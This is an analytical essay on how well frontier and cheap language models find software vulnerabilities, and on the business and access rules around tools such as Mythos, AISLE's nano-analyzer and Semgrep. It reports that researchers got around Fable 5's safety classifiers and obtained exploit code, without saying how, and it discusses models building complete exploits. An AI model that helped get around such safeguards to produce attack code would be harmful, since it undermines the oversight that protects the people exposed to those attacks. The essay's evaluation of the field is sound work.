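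A third exercise used a short Java program that looks vulnerable to SQL injection but discards the user's input before it reaches the database. GPT-OSS 20B noticed this, while GPT-OSS 120B and many large commercial models did not. Fort first ran the exercise in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 now passes it.

Fort concludes from these uneven results that a security firm's advantage lies in "the system, not the model". The models never had to find the function, so he calls their results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He also acknowledges that they only discussed how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and that none proposed the method Mythos had used.

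### The same function after the fix

A reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS 20B the fixed FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and repeated it with six models, running each three times on each version. The models reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed version. Only GPT-OSS 120B was right every time. The most common false argument was that a negative length could pass the new check, but the code stores the length as a number that cannot be negative.

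This result makes the score of eight out of eight much less convincing, because a model that calls everything vulnerable would have scored the same. In the repeat test, half the code was flawed and 18 of the 30 alarms were correct, a precision of 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for flagging everything.

Real code contains far fewer flaws. At the earlier example's rate of 1 flawed function in 1,000, a detector this prone to false alarms would be correct about once in every 670 alarms. The true figure would probably be better, because a repaired function looks more like a dangerous one than most functions do.

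Large models also often flag code that has been repaired. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and its repair. A model got a pair right only if it flagged the flawed version and cleared the repaired one. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both versions in 53 percent of pairs and got 18 percent right. GPT-5.2 flagged both in 82 percent and got 11 percent right.

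Tossing a coin for each function would get both functions right in 25 percent of pairs and both wrong in another 25 percent, whereas Opus got both wrong in only 2 percent. Some of the labels are probably wrong, and some functions are dangerous only because of how other code calls them, which the models weren't given. Still, *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with fewer than 30 percent of model responses containing correct reasoning about both versions of the same code.

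Anthropic had not published a false alarm rate for Mythos either, an omission criticised in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier apparently advises AISLE, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) later reported in *SoK*, a review with several authors from the US standards agency NIST, that independent firms had confirmed 90.6 percent of 1,752 Mythos findings. Those findings had already passed through Anthropic's own filters, so the figure describes Mythos together with its scaffold and isn't comparable with a single answer about a single function.

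### Semgrep's replication

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026) tested five models on the same two flaws. Each model ran eight times on the whole file that contained a flaw and eight times on the function alone. The prompt was roughly "find the vulnerability in this file".

The table shows how many of the eight runs named the right function as their main finding and explained at least part of the mechanism. The counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run lists, which differ slightly from its totals.

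| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

The whole-file results were poor, though slightly better than the zeros suggest. Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after leading with a different bug. Qwen did the same in seven runs on OpenBSD. A reviewer who read those answers to the end would have seen the right function. GPT-5.4 succeeded in two of eight runs, and at that rate four runs would have about a 68 percent chance of at least one success.

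Semgrep's headline claim is that none of the models found the two flaws "without extremely revealing hints". This fits the whole-file test but not the function test, where Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD function and a mechanism in all eight runs. The claim can be right only if isolating the function counts as an extremely revealing hint. The article also presents DeepSeek's whole-file results, five misses and three empty answers, as its results on the FreeBSD function.

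The function scores also have weaknesses. Naming the right function is easy when the model sees only one. Semgrep did not test the models on the fixed versions of the code, so its results don't show how often they would have flagged those too. No FreeBSD answer earned the top grade, which required working out how far the overflow could reach, and that depends on a limit set elsewhere in the code. The mechanism that did earn credit concerned how the code rounds lengths up, which is secondary to the missing check. At least once, DeepSeek described the OpenBSD flaw correctly but concluded that the code was safe.

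### What the prompts gave away

In its OpenBSD prompt, AISLE asked whether the code had any vulnerabilities and then added a hint. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* quotes the hint: "Consider the behavior of the SEQ_LT/SEQ_GT macros with sequence number wraparound." Those macros perform the comparisons that give the wrong answer.

AISLE's hint told the models about the wraparound, which models rarely found on their own. In Semgrep's tests, which didn't include the hint, 32 of the 40 function-level answers on OpenBSD mentioned the missing check and 29 mentioned the empty pointer, but only 4 mentioned the wraparound. Even with the hint, only one of AISLE's eight models put the whole explanation together.

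Semgrep overstates its case when it says AISLE's prompts explain how the flaw works, because the hint covers only one of three parts. Semgrep's own prompt was also leading, since "find the vulnerability" implies that there is one. Anthropic's request to Mythos implied the same, but Mythos could run the program and discard ideas that failed.

On FreeBSD the hints probably mattered less. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 flagged that function every time without being told where the length came from.

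### Giving models the file and some tools

Two other teams gave models the right file and let them investigate it. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The model first divided the file into chunks, then a separate agent examined each chunk and could look up anything else in the project. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in three runs out of three. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three, while GPT-5.4 never did. On flaws in the video library FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, both models came close but missed the actual cause.

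Vidoc's test is better evidence than AISLE's first test that the system around the model matters. Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, but it found the flaw in Vidoc's test without a person picking out the function. However, Vidoc knew which file to scan, and it doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other chunks. The FreeBSD file alone had 42 chunks. The method wasn't especially cheap either, at up to $30 per file, while Anthropic's thousand Mythos runs on OpenBSD averaged just under $20 each. Like AISLE, Vidoc sells a system built around a model, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

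The second team got much weaker results. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos and ran each model three times per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, including all three attempts at the FreeBSD flaw. Kimi K2 failed in all 18 attempts. A model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, but its technical identifier belongs to a version of Opus from May 2025, so the result is probably weak evidence about Opus 4.7. None of the three models found the OpenBSD flaw.

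In AISLE's test, Kimi K2 recognised the isolated FreeBSD function and partly explained the OpenBSD flaw. When David and Gervais gave it whole files, it submitted 21 candidates, none of which was the target flaw. The versions of Kimi may differ, but David and Gervais report that all three models settled early on something else in the file that looked suspicious. Their setup was also strict, allowing each worker 15 minutes, 30 tool calls and only one finding.

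### nano-analyzer

AISLE responded to the complaint about isolated functions by scanning every file in a project. Fort's *System Over Model* introduced nano-analyzer, a program of about 1,700 lines that puts each file through the same three steps. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence. The model cannot run the code it is analysing. By default, all three steps use GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time.

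Fort first tested nano-analyzer on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Six models each ran three times on the flawed version and three times on the fixed one. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed version and wrongly reported it in one of 18 on the fixed version. The change in GPT-OSS 20B's results is the best evidence in the dispute for Fort's thesis. When asked directly, the model had flagged the fixed function as vulnerable in all three runs. Within nano-analyzer it never did, but it now missed the real flaw in one of three runs.

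Two choices made the test easier to pass. Fort wrote the prompts after the flaw was public and tuned them for common memory errors of this kind. A run on the fixed file also passed if it didn't report that flaw, whatever else it reported. Of AISLE's own OpenSSL discoveries, nano-analyzer reliably found only a handful, and some of the others were not found by any model.

Fort then scanned FreeBSD's entire kernel, the core of the operating system, in 10 hours. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and all the tests on known flaws cost under $100 in total.

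Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Fort's team sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 using coding assistants, and some were real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainer for network file sharing confirmed one, which existed because this code lacked a fix from 2017. AISLE also reported a memory error about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were real or estimate how many of the hundreds ranked below them were, so the scan's precision is unknown.

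Finding new bugs in FreeBSD for under $100 is impressive, and a test on a known flaw could not have shown that this was possible. But Fort doesn't claim that nano-analyzer found the OpenBSD flaw. He argues that the FreeBSD flaw would turn up in a scan of any directory, because the program treats each file separately. He is right about detection, but that doesn't show that the flaw would have ranked among the 30 to 40 findings that somebody read.

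### A reproduction with local models

In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher ran nano-analyzer on about 50 files of FreeBSD's network code, rather than just one. The researcher used GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, both of which fit on a single consumer graphics card. All the experiments together cost about $12 on rented hardware.

At first both models seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma cited a length check that the code doesn't contain. GPT-OSS found the overflow, but the three reviews of its finding came back uncertain, valid and uncertain, so the program dropped it. When the researcher repeated the failed steps, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and the GPT-OSS finding survived review in 11 of 14 attempts. The first run alone would have been misleading, and most of AISLE's published results rest on one to three runs.

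False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemma's first run left 30 findings after review. The researcher checked all of them against the source code and found one real defect, an unrelated bug that could make the system freeze, for a precision of about 3 percent. At the same number of findings per file, 35,000 files would produce 21,000 findings, far more than the hundreds Fort reports. The difference may come from the model, the number of review rounds or the code, since network code contains more that looks suspicious than most kernel code does.

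The researcher then added a filter that asks the same model whether an attacker could reach the flaw. It cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS's from 21 to 4. When the researcher fed in the known flaw separately, it passed the filter all five times. This again supports the view that a better system can make up for a weak model. However, the researcher designed the filter after reading the findings, and describes the five remaining Gemma findings as reachable but harmless cases that still need checking. The filter may therefore have discarded the one real defect. The researcher also sells a course on building such systems.

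### Searching and recognising

Before anyone can fix a flaw, the system has to look at the right code, the model has to recognise the flaw, and the finding has to rank high enough for a person to read it. The chance of success is the product of these three probabilities. AISLE's first test measured only whether the model could recognise the flaw.

| Test | What the models saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
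|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, isolated function | The function and a hint | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep, function | The function | 8 of 8 runs for Opus 4.6 and for GPT-5.4 | All three parts in 1 of 8 runs for Opus 4.6, none for GPT-5.4 |
| Vidoc Security | The file, in chunks, with tools | 3 of 3 for both models | 3 of 3 for Opus 4.6, 0 of 3 for GPT-5.4 |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | The file, with a briefing and reviews | 13 of 18 runs | Not reported |
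| David and Gervais | The file, with tools | 4 of 9 attempts | 0 of 9 attempts |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file | 0 of 8 for Opus 4.6, 2 of 8 for GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 for each |

The tests used different models and definitions of success, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Cheap models can find the FreeBSD flaw when the system directs their attention. Only Opus 4.6, a frontier model, succeeded repeatedly on the OpenBSD flaw without a hint.

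Fort responds to the first hurdle by arguing that a cheap model can read everything, so nobody needs to guess where to look. This works, but it shifts the difficulty to the third hurdle. Suppose a scan leaves 500 findings and a team reads 35. If the findings were ranked at random, a real flaw among them would have a 7 percent chance of being read. Fort's ranking must be better than chance, since it has produced real bugs, but nobody has measured how much better.

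The wraparound hint in AISLE's OpenBSD prompt isn't as artificial as critics suggest, because a scaffold could ask about wraparound in every function. But the scaffold would also have to ask about lengths, released memory, missing permissions and so on, and each question would produce more false alarms.

Semgrep argues that discovering a flaw is far harder than verifying it, and that rediscovery means little without a count of false positives. This objection holds against the isolated-function test, is weaker against nano-analyzer, which found new bugs, and doesn't apply to AISLE's commercial system. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort credits that system and Anthropic with three FreeBSD advisories each in April 2026. But the commercial system can use any model, so its successes don't show what cheap models can do. AISLE's later benchmark, by Simecek and colleagues,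 tests cheap models, but it also gives them the right files.

### Epoch AI's review

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the progress of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

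The index mostly measures exploitation. In many of its benchmarks, the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to write a working attack. The index also includes some network attacks and puzzles. Seven months is therefore mainly an estimate of progress in exploiting flaws, and it can't show whether Mythos finds more flaws.

Epoch AI also explains why others had seen no gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5. Some had tested an early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Others had used saturated benchmarks, on which leading systems score too close to the achievable maximum to be told apart.

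Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for vulnerability discovery, so it turned to public records. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mythos may not account for the whole increase, because people were also searching much harder after Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. An older model with the same money might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much Mythos improves discovery on a fixed budget, and that its advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Epoch AI also gives weight to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), which reports that Mythos found a single low-severity vulnerability when it scanned curl, one of the most heavily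 audited programs.

Anthropic's own tests come closer to a fair comparison. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and recorded the worst crash from each run. Claude Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Extra runs can't explain the difference because each model had the same number, but the cost probably differed. Fort assumed that Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, and nobody has published results for Opus with five runs per entry point. The tests also counted crashes, which are only the first sign of a possible vulnerability.

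Other evidence favours Mythos. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos did substantially better than GPT-5.5 in XBOW's tests on website flaws when both models had to work from source code alone.

Sources disagree much less about exploitation. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos's ability to build complete attacks worried Anthropic most. Semgrep's *Mythos* also describes exploitation as the model's biggest advance, and Fort accepts that it may depend more on frontier models. So even if cheap models could find every vulnerability Mythos finds, Anthropic would still have had a reason to restrict it.

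### What newer models have changed

By November 2026 it was no longer in doubt that open-weight models can find real flaws on their own. Lbath and colleagues date the change to April 2026, when Chrome's maintainers confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent running on Kimi K2.5. In October, a published scaffold ran the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on a production codebase, and 94.5 percent of the resulting reports proved correct, a rate as high as the best figures for Mythos. The review estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months across twelve security benchmarks.

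The ability to exploit flaws has also spread. In one benchmark, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August, built complete exploits for browser flaws at a rate close to Mythos Preview's.

These models' high precision doesn't show that they can find the flaws Mythos found. A system that reports only obvious errors can be right 95 percent of the time and miss everything difficult. Lbath and colleagues found that only systems restricted to selected partners, such as Mythos, reached expert-level precision on code that people and fuzzers had examined for years. The OpenBSD flaw was in such code.

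Semgrep's August 2026 comparison measured recall. Mythos found 13.9 percent of the 144 access-control flaws, and the open-weight GLM 5.2 found 16.0 percent, a lead of about three flaws. GLM 5.2 also had slightly higher precision and cost $4.29 a run. Mythos, presumably Mythos 5, ran inside Claude Security, to which Anthropic had added it four days earlier. The open-weight models ran with a standard prompt, and Semgrep scored them differently from Mythos.

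Semgrep admits that it can't separate Mythos from the product around it. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds, while the best and worst models without special scaffolds differed by a factor of 5.7. This supports Fort's argument about systems, though Semgrep sells one of the three scaffolds.

### An experiment that would settle it

The April tests changed the model, the scaffold, the prompt and the amount of code at once. A better experiment would run Mythos and a few cheap models in both Anthropic's scaffold and AISLE's, on the same projects. If the cheap models matched Mythos in AISLE's scaffold, Fort would be right that the system matters most. If Mythos stayed well ahead in both, the model would matter more than he thinks. Each combination would need many runs, because a single run can miss a flaw that the next 17 runs find.

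The code should contain unpublished flaws, to rule out memorisation. David and Gervais also call for tests on code without the known flaws, to measure false alarms. They want rules for when a search stops to be published in advance, because otherwise a company can search until it finds something and report only the cost of the successful run.

Each system should have the same budget, including the time people spend checking its findings, because a comparison that counts only tokens would favour whichever system produces the most false alarms. AISLE could repeat its whole nano-analyzer project at least 200 times for the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. But if checking one finding takes an hour and costs $100, checking 40 findings costs $4,000, more than 40 times AISLE's bill for the models.

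The judges should see all reports in the same format, without knowing which system produced them, and should give credit for every real flaw. Rediscovery tests usually don't. *SWE-Test* (2026) points out that an agent scores nothing for finding a different genuine flaw. In David and Gervais's test, GPT-5.5 found a real flaw in FFmpeg, but the task was to find another one in the same file.

Nobody would know the total number of flaws, but the judges could pool all the real ones the systems found and work out each system's share. If Mythos found 30 real flaws and a cheap system found 20, with 10 in common, the pool would hold 40. Mythos would have found 75 percent of them and the cheap system 50 percent. The judges could use the same count to see whether the cheap system found only easy flaws or also some that Mythos missed.

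## Labs as suppliers and rivals of security firms

AISLE would still need models to run in its scaffold, even if the scaffold made cheap ones as good as Mythos at finding flaws. Specialised firms rent many of their models from frontier labs, which decide who may use the strongest ones and at what price. The labs also sell scanners to these firms' customers.

### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists three sellers of security products (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco) along with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000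 searches like the $20,000 one on OpenBSD. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Some of the largest security companies had access to Mythos from the start, and XBOW had tested it by May. AISLE says it works without Mythos (Fort, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*).

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to another 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

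On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to a much wider range of applicants, with three levels of access that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
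| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

Small firms have a realistic chance of getting Red Team Access. A penetration-testing firm can support its application with a recent CVE credit in its own name, though this doesn't guarantee approval. Specialised firms that have spent a year collecting CVEs can now use them to seek access to better models.

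The labs still have the advantage because they write the criteria for access. Anthropic can also decide on its own to narrow or withdraw a firm's access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Using a lab's model for customers

Approval covers only a firm's own code, products and independent research. To use the reduced safeguards in work for customers, a firm needs a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

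- **Managed service.** The firm's staff run the model and review the finished work. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- **Constrained product.** Customers use a defensive tool themselves but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only with Defense Access.
- **Unconstrained product.** This covers everything else, such as a tool whose users can prompt the model. Anthropic doesn't accept applications for these yet.

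The rules most restrict firms that sell automated attacks. Penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which isn't available for constrained products. A firm like XBOW that wanted to attack customers' systems with Mythos would apparently have to offer a managed service and have its staff review every result, losing much of the benefit of automation. It could still build its product on another company's model.

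OpenAI has a similar programme. EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* reports that approved security providers can use OpenAI's cyber models in commercial tools, managed services and client projects, but their customers get no direct access. Having two possible suppliers gives specialised firms some bargaining power, since a firm that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI.

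### When safeguards block legitimate work

Firms without special access run into the models' safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has much stricter classifiers. When these classifiers block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

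The classifiers block some legitimate work on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they stop clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as a request to find vulnerabilities, and some that are probably harmless. Blocking this last group makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through.

Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, a figure that includes sessions unrelated to security, such as writing essays or planning holidays. A security firm would presumably be blocked far more often, because nearly all its requests are about vulnerabilities.

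Even a low block rate can affect most long scans. If the classifier blocks 5 percent of requests at random and a scan takes 20 requests, the weaker model will do at least one step in 64 percent of scans (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Blocks hinder a security firm most when it tries to confirm a flaw. XBOW's validators rely on an agent carrying out a real attack, and Anthropic gives validating exploits as an example of work that Claude may block. Cycode, which sells tools for securing software development, joined the verification programme to get past such blocks. ArmorCode, another security company, was accepted in August (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). Approved users still get some refusals, and ransomware and mass data theft stay blocked for everyone.

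### The labs' own security products

Anthropic put Claude Security into public beta on 30 April 2026 for customers on its Enterprise plan, according to SQ Magazine. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7 at first and has offered scans with Mythos 5 since 21 August. A user picks a repository, and the product lists flaws with severity and confidence ratings and suggested fixes. A person has to approve each patch.

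Both labs expect security to become a substantial business. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic, in a securities filing of 26 October, called cybersecurity a near-term opportunity and warned that attackers could use its models' ability to find weaknesses. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, expects cybersecurity to be a "huge business" for OpenAI within two years. These expectations don't show how much either lab earns from security today.

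The labs' biggest commercial advantage is that many companies are already their customers. A company with a Claude Enterprise plan can switch on Claude Security in its admin settings. A startup selling a rival scanner first has to find that company, pass its security review and negotiate a contract. OpenAI's Codex Security has a similar advantage with programmers who already use Codex.

But the labs also need security companies to reach customers. Hospitals, utilities and banks already rely on other companies' security products and consultants, so Anthropic is working with partners to build Mythos 5 into those products. Cyber Daily reports that the consulting company Accenture sells services based on Claude Security. Anthropic has also enlisted 11 firms for industrial systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). These partnerships help companies with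 many existing clients more than they help a young firm whose main asset is a good scanner.

Some firms are both partners and competitors of the labs. Semgrep is one of OpenAI's Daybreak partners, but it also sells its own scanner and publishes tests in which the labs' models do badly.

### Price

Mythos has become 60 percent cheaper. Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. The lower price helps firms that rent Anthropic's models, but it weakens the sales pitch of firms that advertise cheap models.

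Anthropic charges Claude Security customers only for the tokens they use. A scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million would cost the customer $1,500 at Mythos 5's list prices. A specialised firm running the same scan on Mythos would pay Anthropic the same amount and would also have to pay its own engineers. Unless it gets a discount, it can't match Anthropic's price without losing money. Economists call it a margin squeeze when a supplier charges its competitors about as much as it charges its own customers.

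A firm can cut its costs by using the expensive model less. DeepSeek V4 Flash could read all 100 million tokens for $9, and Mythos could then reread the most suspicious tenth for $100. That would cut the cost of reading from $1,000 to $109. But Mythos would not read the code that DeepSeek failed to flag, and in HoF-Bench the median cheap model missed about two thirds of the flaws in C code.

The labs therefore have a price advantage over firms that sell little more than access to Mythos, but specialised firms have the advantage when cheaper models are good enough for most of the work, as they may be for JavaScript and PHP.

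### When a supplier gives the product away

Anthropic's OSS Scanner checks open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up. The company is also giving $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source projects patch flaws, automate scanning or make whole classes of attack impossible.

Specialised firms probably lose little direct revenue to free scans, since volunteer maintainers rarely have money for a scanner, but they may lose publicity. AISLE made its name by finding flaws in OpenSSL and curl, and it can't claim credit for flaws that Anthropic finds first. The two companies have already independently reported the same OpenSSL flaw. As free scans spread, well-known projects may have fewer easily found flaws left, which would make it harder for a new firm to prove itself as AISLE did.

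Free discovery could also create demand for other services. OSS Scanner sends its reports without a person checking them, and Anthropic warns that some may be wrong. As more reports arrive, it becomes more valuable to know which are real and to have fixes ready. A bank that relies on hundreds of open-source programs might pay for that help even if the programs' maintainers can't.

AISLE seems to be moving in this direction. In October 2026 it announced tools that prove whether a flaw is exploitable, and a firewall that blocks malicious software packages. It says the firewall caught a compromised version of LiteLLM, a popular library for working with language models, three minutes after its release.

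Moving from discovery to triage and patching may not protect specialised firms for long, because Anthropic's Claude Security already triages its findings and suggests patches.

### Who sees the code

A company that uses a hosted scanner sends its source code, and possibly a list of its unfixed flaws, to someone else's computers. Anthropic generally requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption can avoid this retention for internal work, but not for a constrained product they sell to customers.

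This leaves a specialised firm's prompts, and much of what makes its scaffold work, with a competitor. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, which would ease the problem.

Firms that can run everything on the customer's hardware have an advantage with customers such as defence ministries, which can't send secret code to a model on the public internet. Cohere says organisations increasingly want AI for private clouds and for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, but it sells AI for both and so isn't a neutral judge of demand.

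### The June 2026 suspension

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

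The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's defence gave some support to AISLE's claim that finding ordinary flaws doesn't take a frontier model. But these flaws were simple and already known, so the tests don't show that Kimi could find difficult ones.

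By Sunday, more than a hundred technology and security executives had signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. They included people from Adobe, Zoom and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026; Global Trade Alert, *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing members may have waited longer for Mythos 5, because on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

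Fort published AISLE's response while the models were still offline. Three weeks before the ban, he had told officials at NATO headquarters that anyone who depends on a single US company is "one government directive away" from losing their cyberdefences. He was right about that, but he exaggerates when he describes Mythos as restricted to a handful of US-based organisations. By then, about 200 organisations in many countries had access.

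The suspension did less damage than it might have because Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's stayed online. A firm that could switch to Claude Opus or GPT-5.5 lost some quality but could keep working. The episode therefore gives firms a strong reason not to depend on one model, but a weaker reason to give up American models altogether. That would be necessary only if a future order covered several labs at once.

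### The case for models nobody can switch off

Once a firm has downloaded an open-weight model, the supplier can't raise the price, block a request or withdraw access. The firm can also train the model further on its own data and run it on an air-gapped network. Fort says AISLE's system can work this way, but acknowledges that governments could still regulate it.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, makes the same case for countries, and he too is recommending what his company sells. Fortune (2026) reports his view that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers and build systems they control.

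Using open-weight models to avoid depending on the labs has drawbacks. Lbath and colleagues found that these models still trail closed ones in security, and customers have to buy and maintain the hardware. Several of the strongest, including GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, come from Chinese companies, and a Western government may be unwilling to use them for defence. If a model's developer stops releasing new versions, a security firm can keep using the old one while attackers move on to better ones.

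AISLE's record doesn't show how much quality a customer gives up. Fort says AISLE found more than 200 CVEs with "widely available or open-source-derived models". That description could include rented models such as Claude, and Fort doesn't say how many of the flaws AISLE found using only models that can run offline.

### AISLE's sale to Cohere

Cohere announced on 15 October 2026 that it planned to buy AISLE, but the two companies had signed only a letter of intent. Cohere did not immediately disclose the price, the structure of the deal or the expected closing date (Deschamps, 2026, *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*). It completed the purchase on 13 November, still without disclosing the financial terms.

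AISLE's team of 50 joined Cohere, a company of more than 800 people, according to *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (Scott, 2026). AISLE co-founder Ondřej Vlček now runs a new division called Cohere Cyber, and his co-founder Jaya Baloo is in charge of Cohere's own security. Prague becomes Cohere's global centre for AI security.

The sale to Cohere solves some of AISLE's problems. Cohere already sells to governments and companies that want AI on their own hardware, so AISLE gains a sales force. It also gains a richer parent, as Cohere has secured most of a funding round worth 7 billion Canadian dollars, and a supplier that has no reason to cut it off.

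AISLE now belongs to Cohere, which trains its own models and has an obvious reason to prefer them. If those models are weaker at finding flaws than Claude or GLM, AISLE will have to choose between serving its parent's interests and getting the best scan results. Customers who liked AISLE because it could use any model have reason to ask whether that will continue.

On the same day, Cohere also announced its purchase of cubic, a London startup whose AI reviews code as programmers write it. Cohere did not disclose that price either, so the two deals don't show how much such tools are worth. In both cases Cohere chose to buy security tools rather than build them, which suggests the tools are hard to copy or at least slow to build.

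### What customers are buying

Companies are spending more on security because AI is finding so many flaws, according to The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’*. Vijay Rayapati, chief executive of the software startup Atomicwork, told his roughly 30 engineers to stop all other work and focus on security after several incidents within 48 hours.

A company in that position needs its flaws fixed quickly and may not care much which model finds them. A longer list of possible flaws would only add to the work of Rayapati's 30 engineers. Many of the products on sale therefore include help with fixes. Claude Security suggests patches, AISLE sells fixes alongside its findings, and consultancies such as Accenture supply people to do the work.

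### Whether better models will make the system unnecessary

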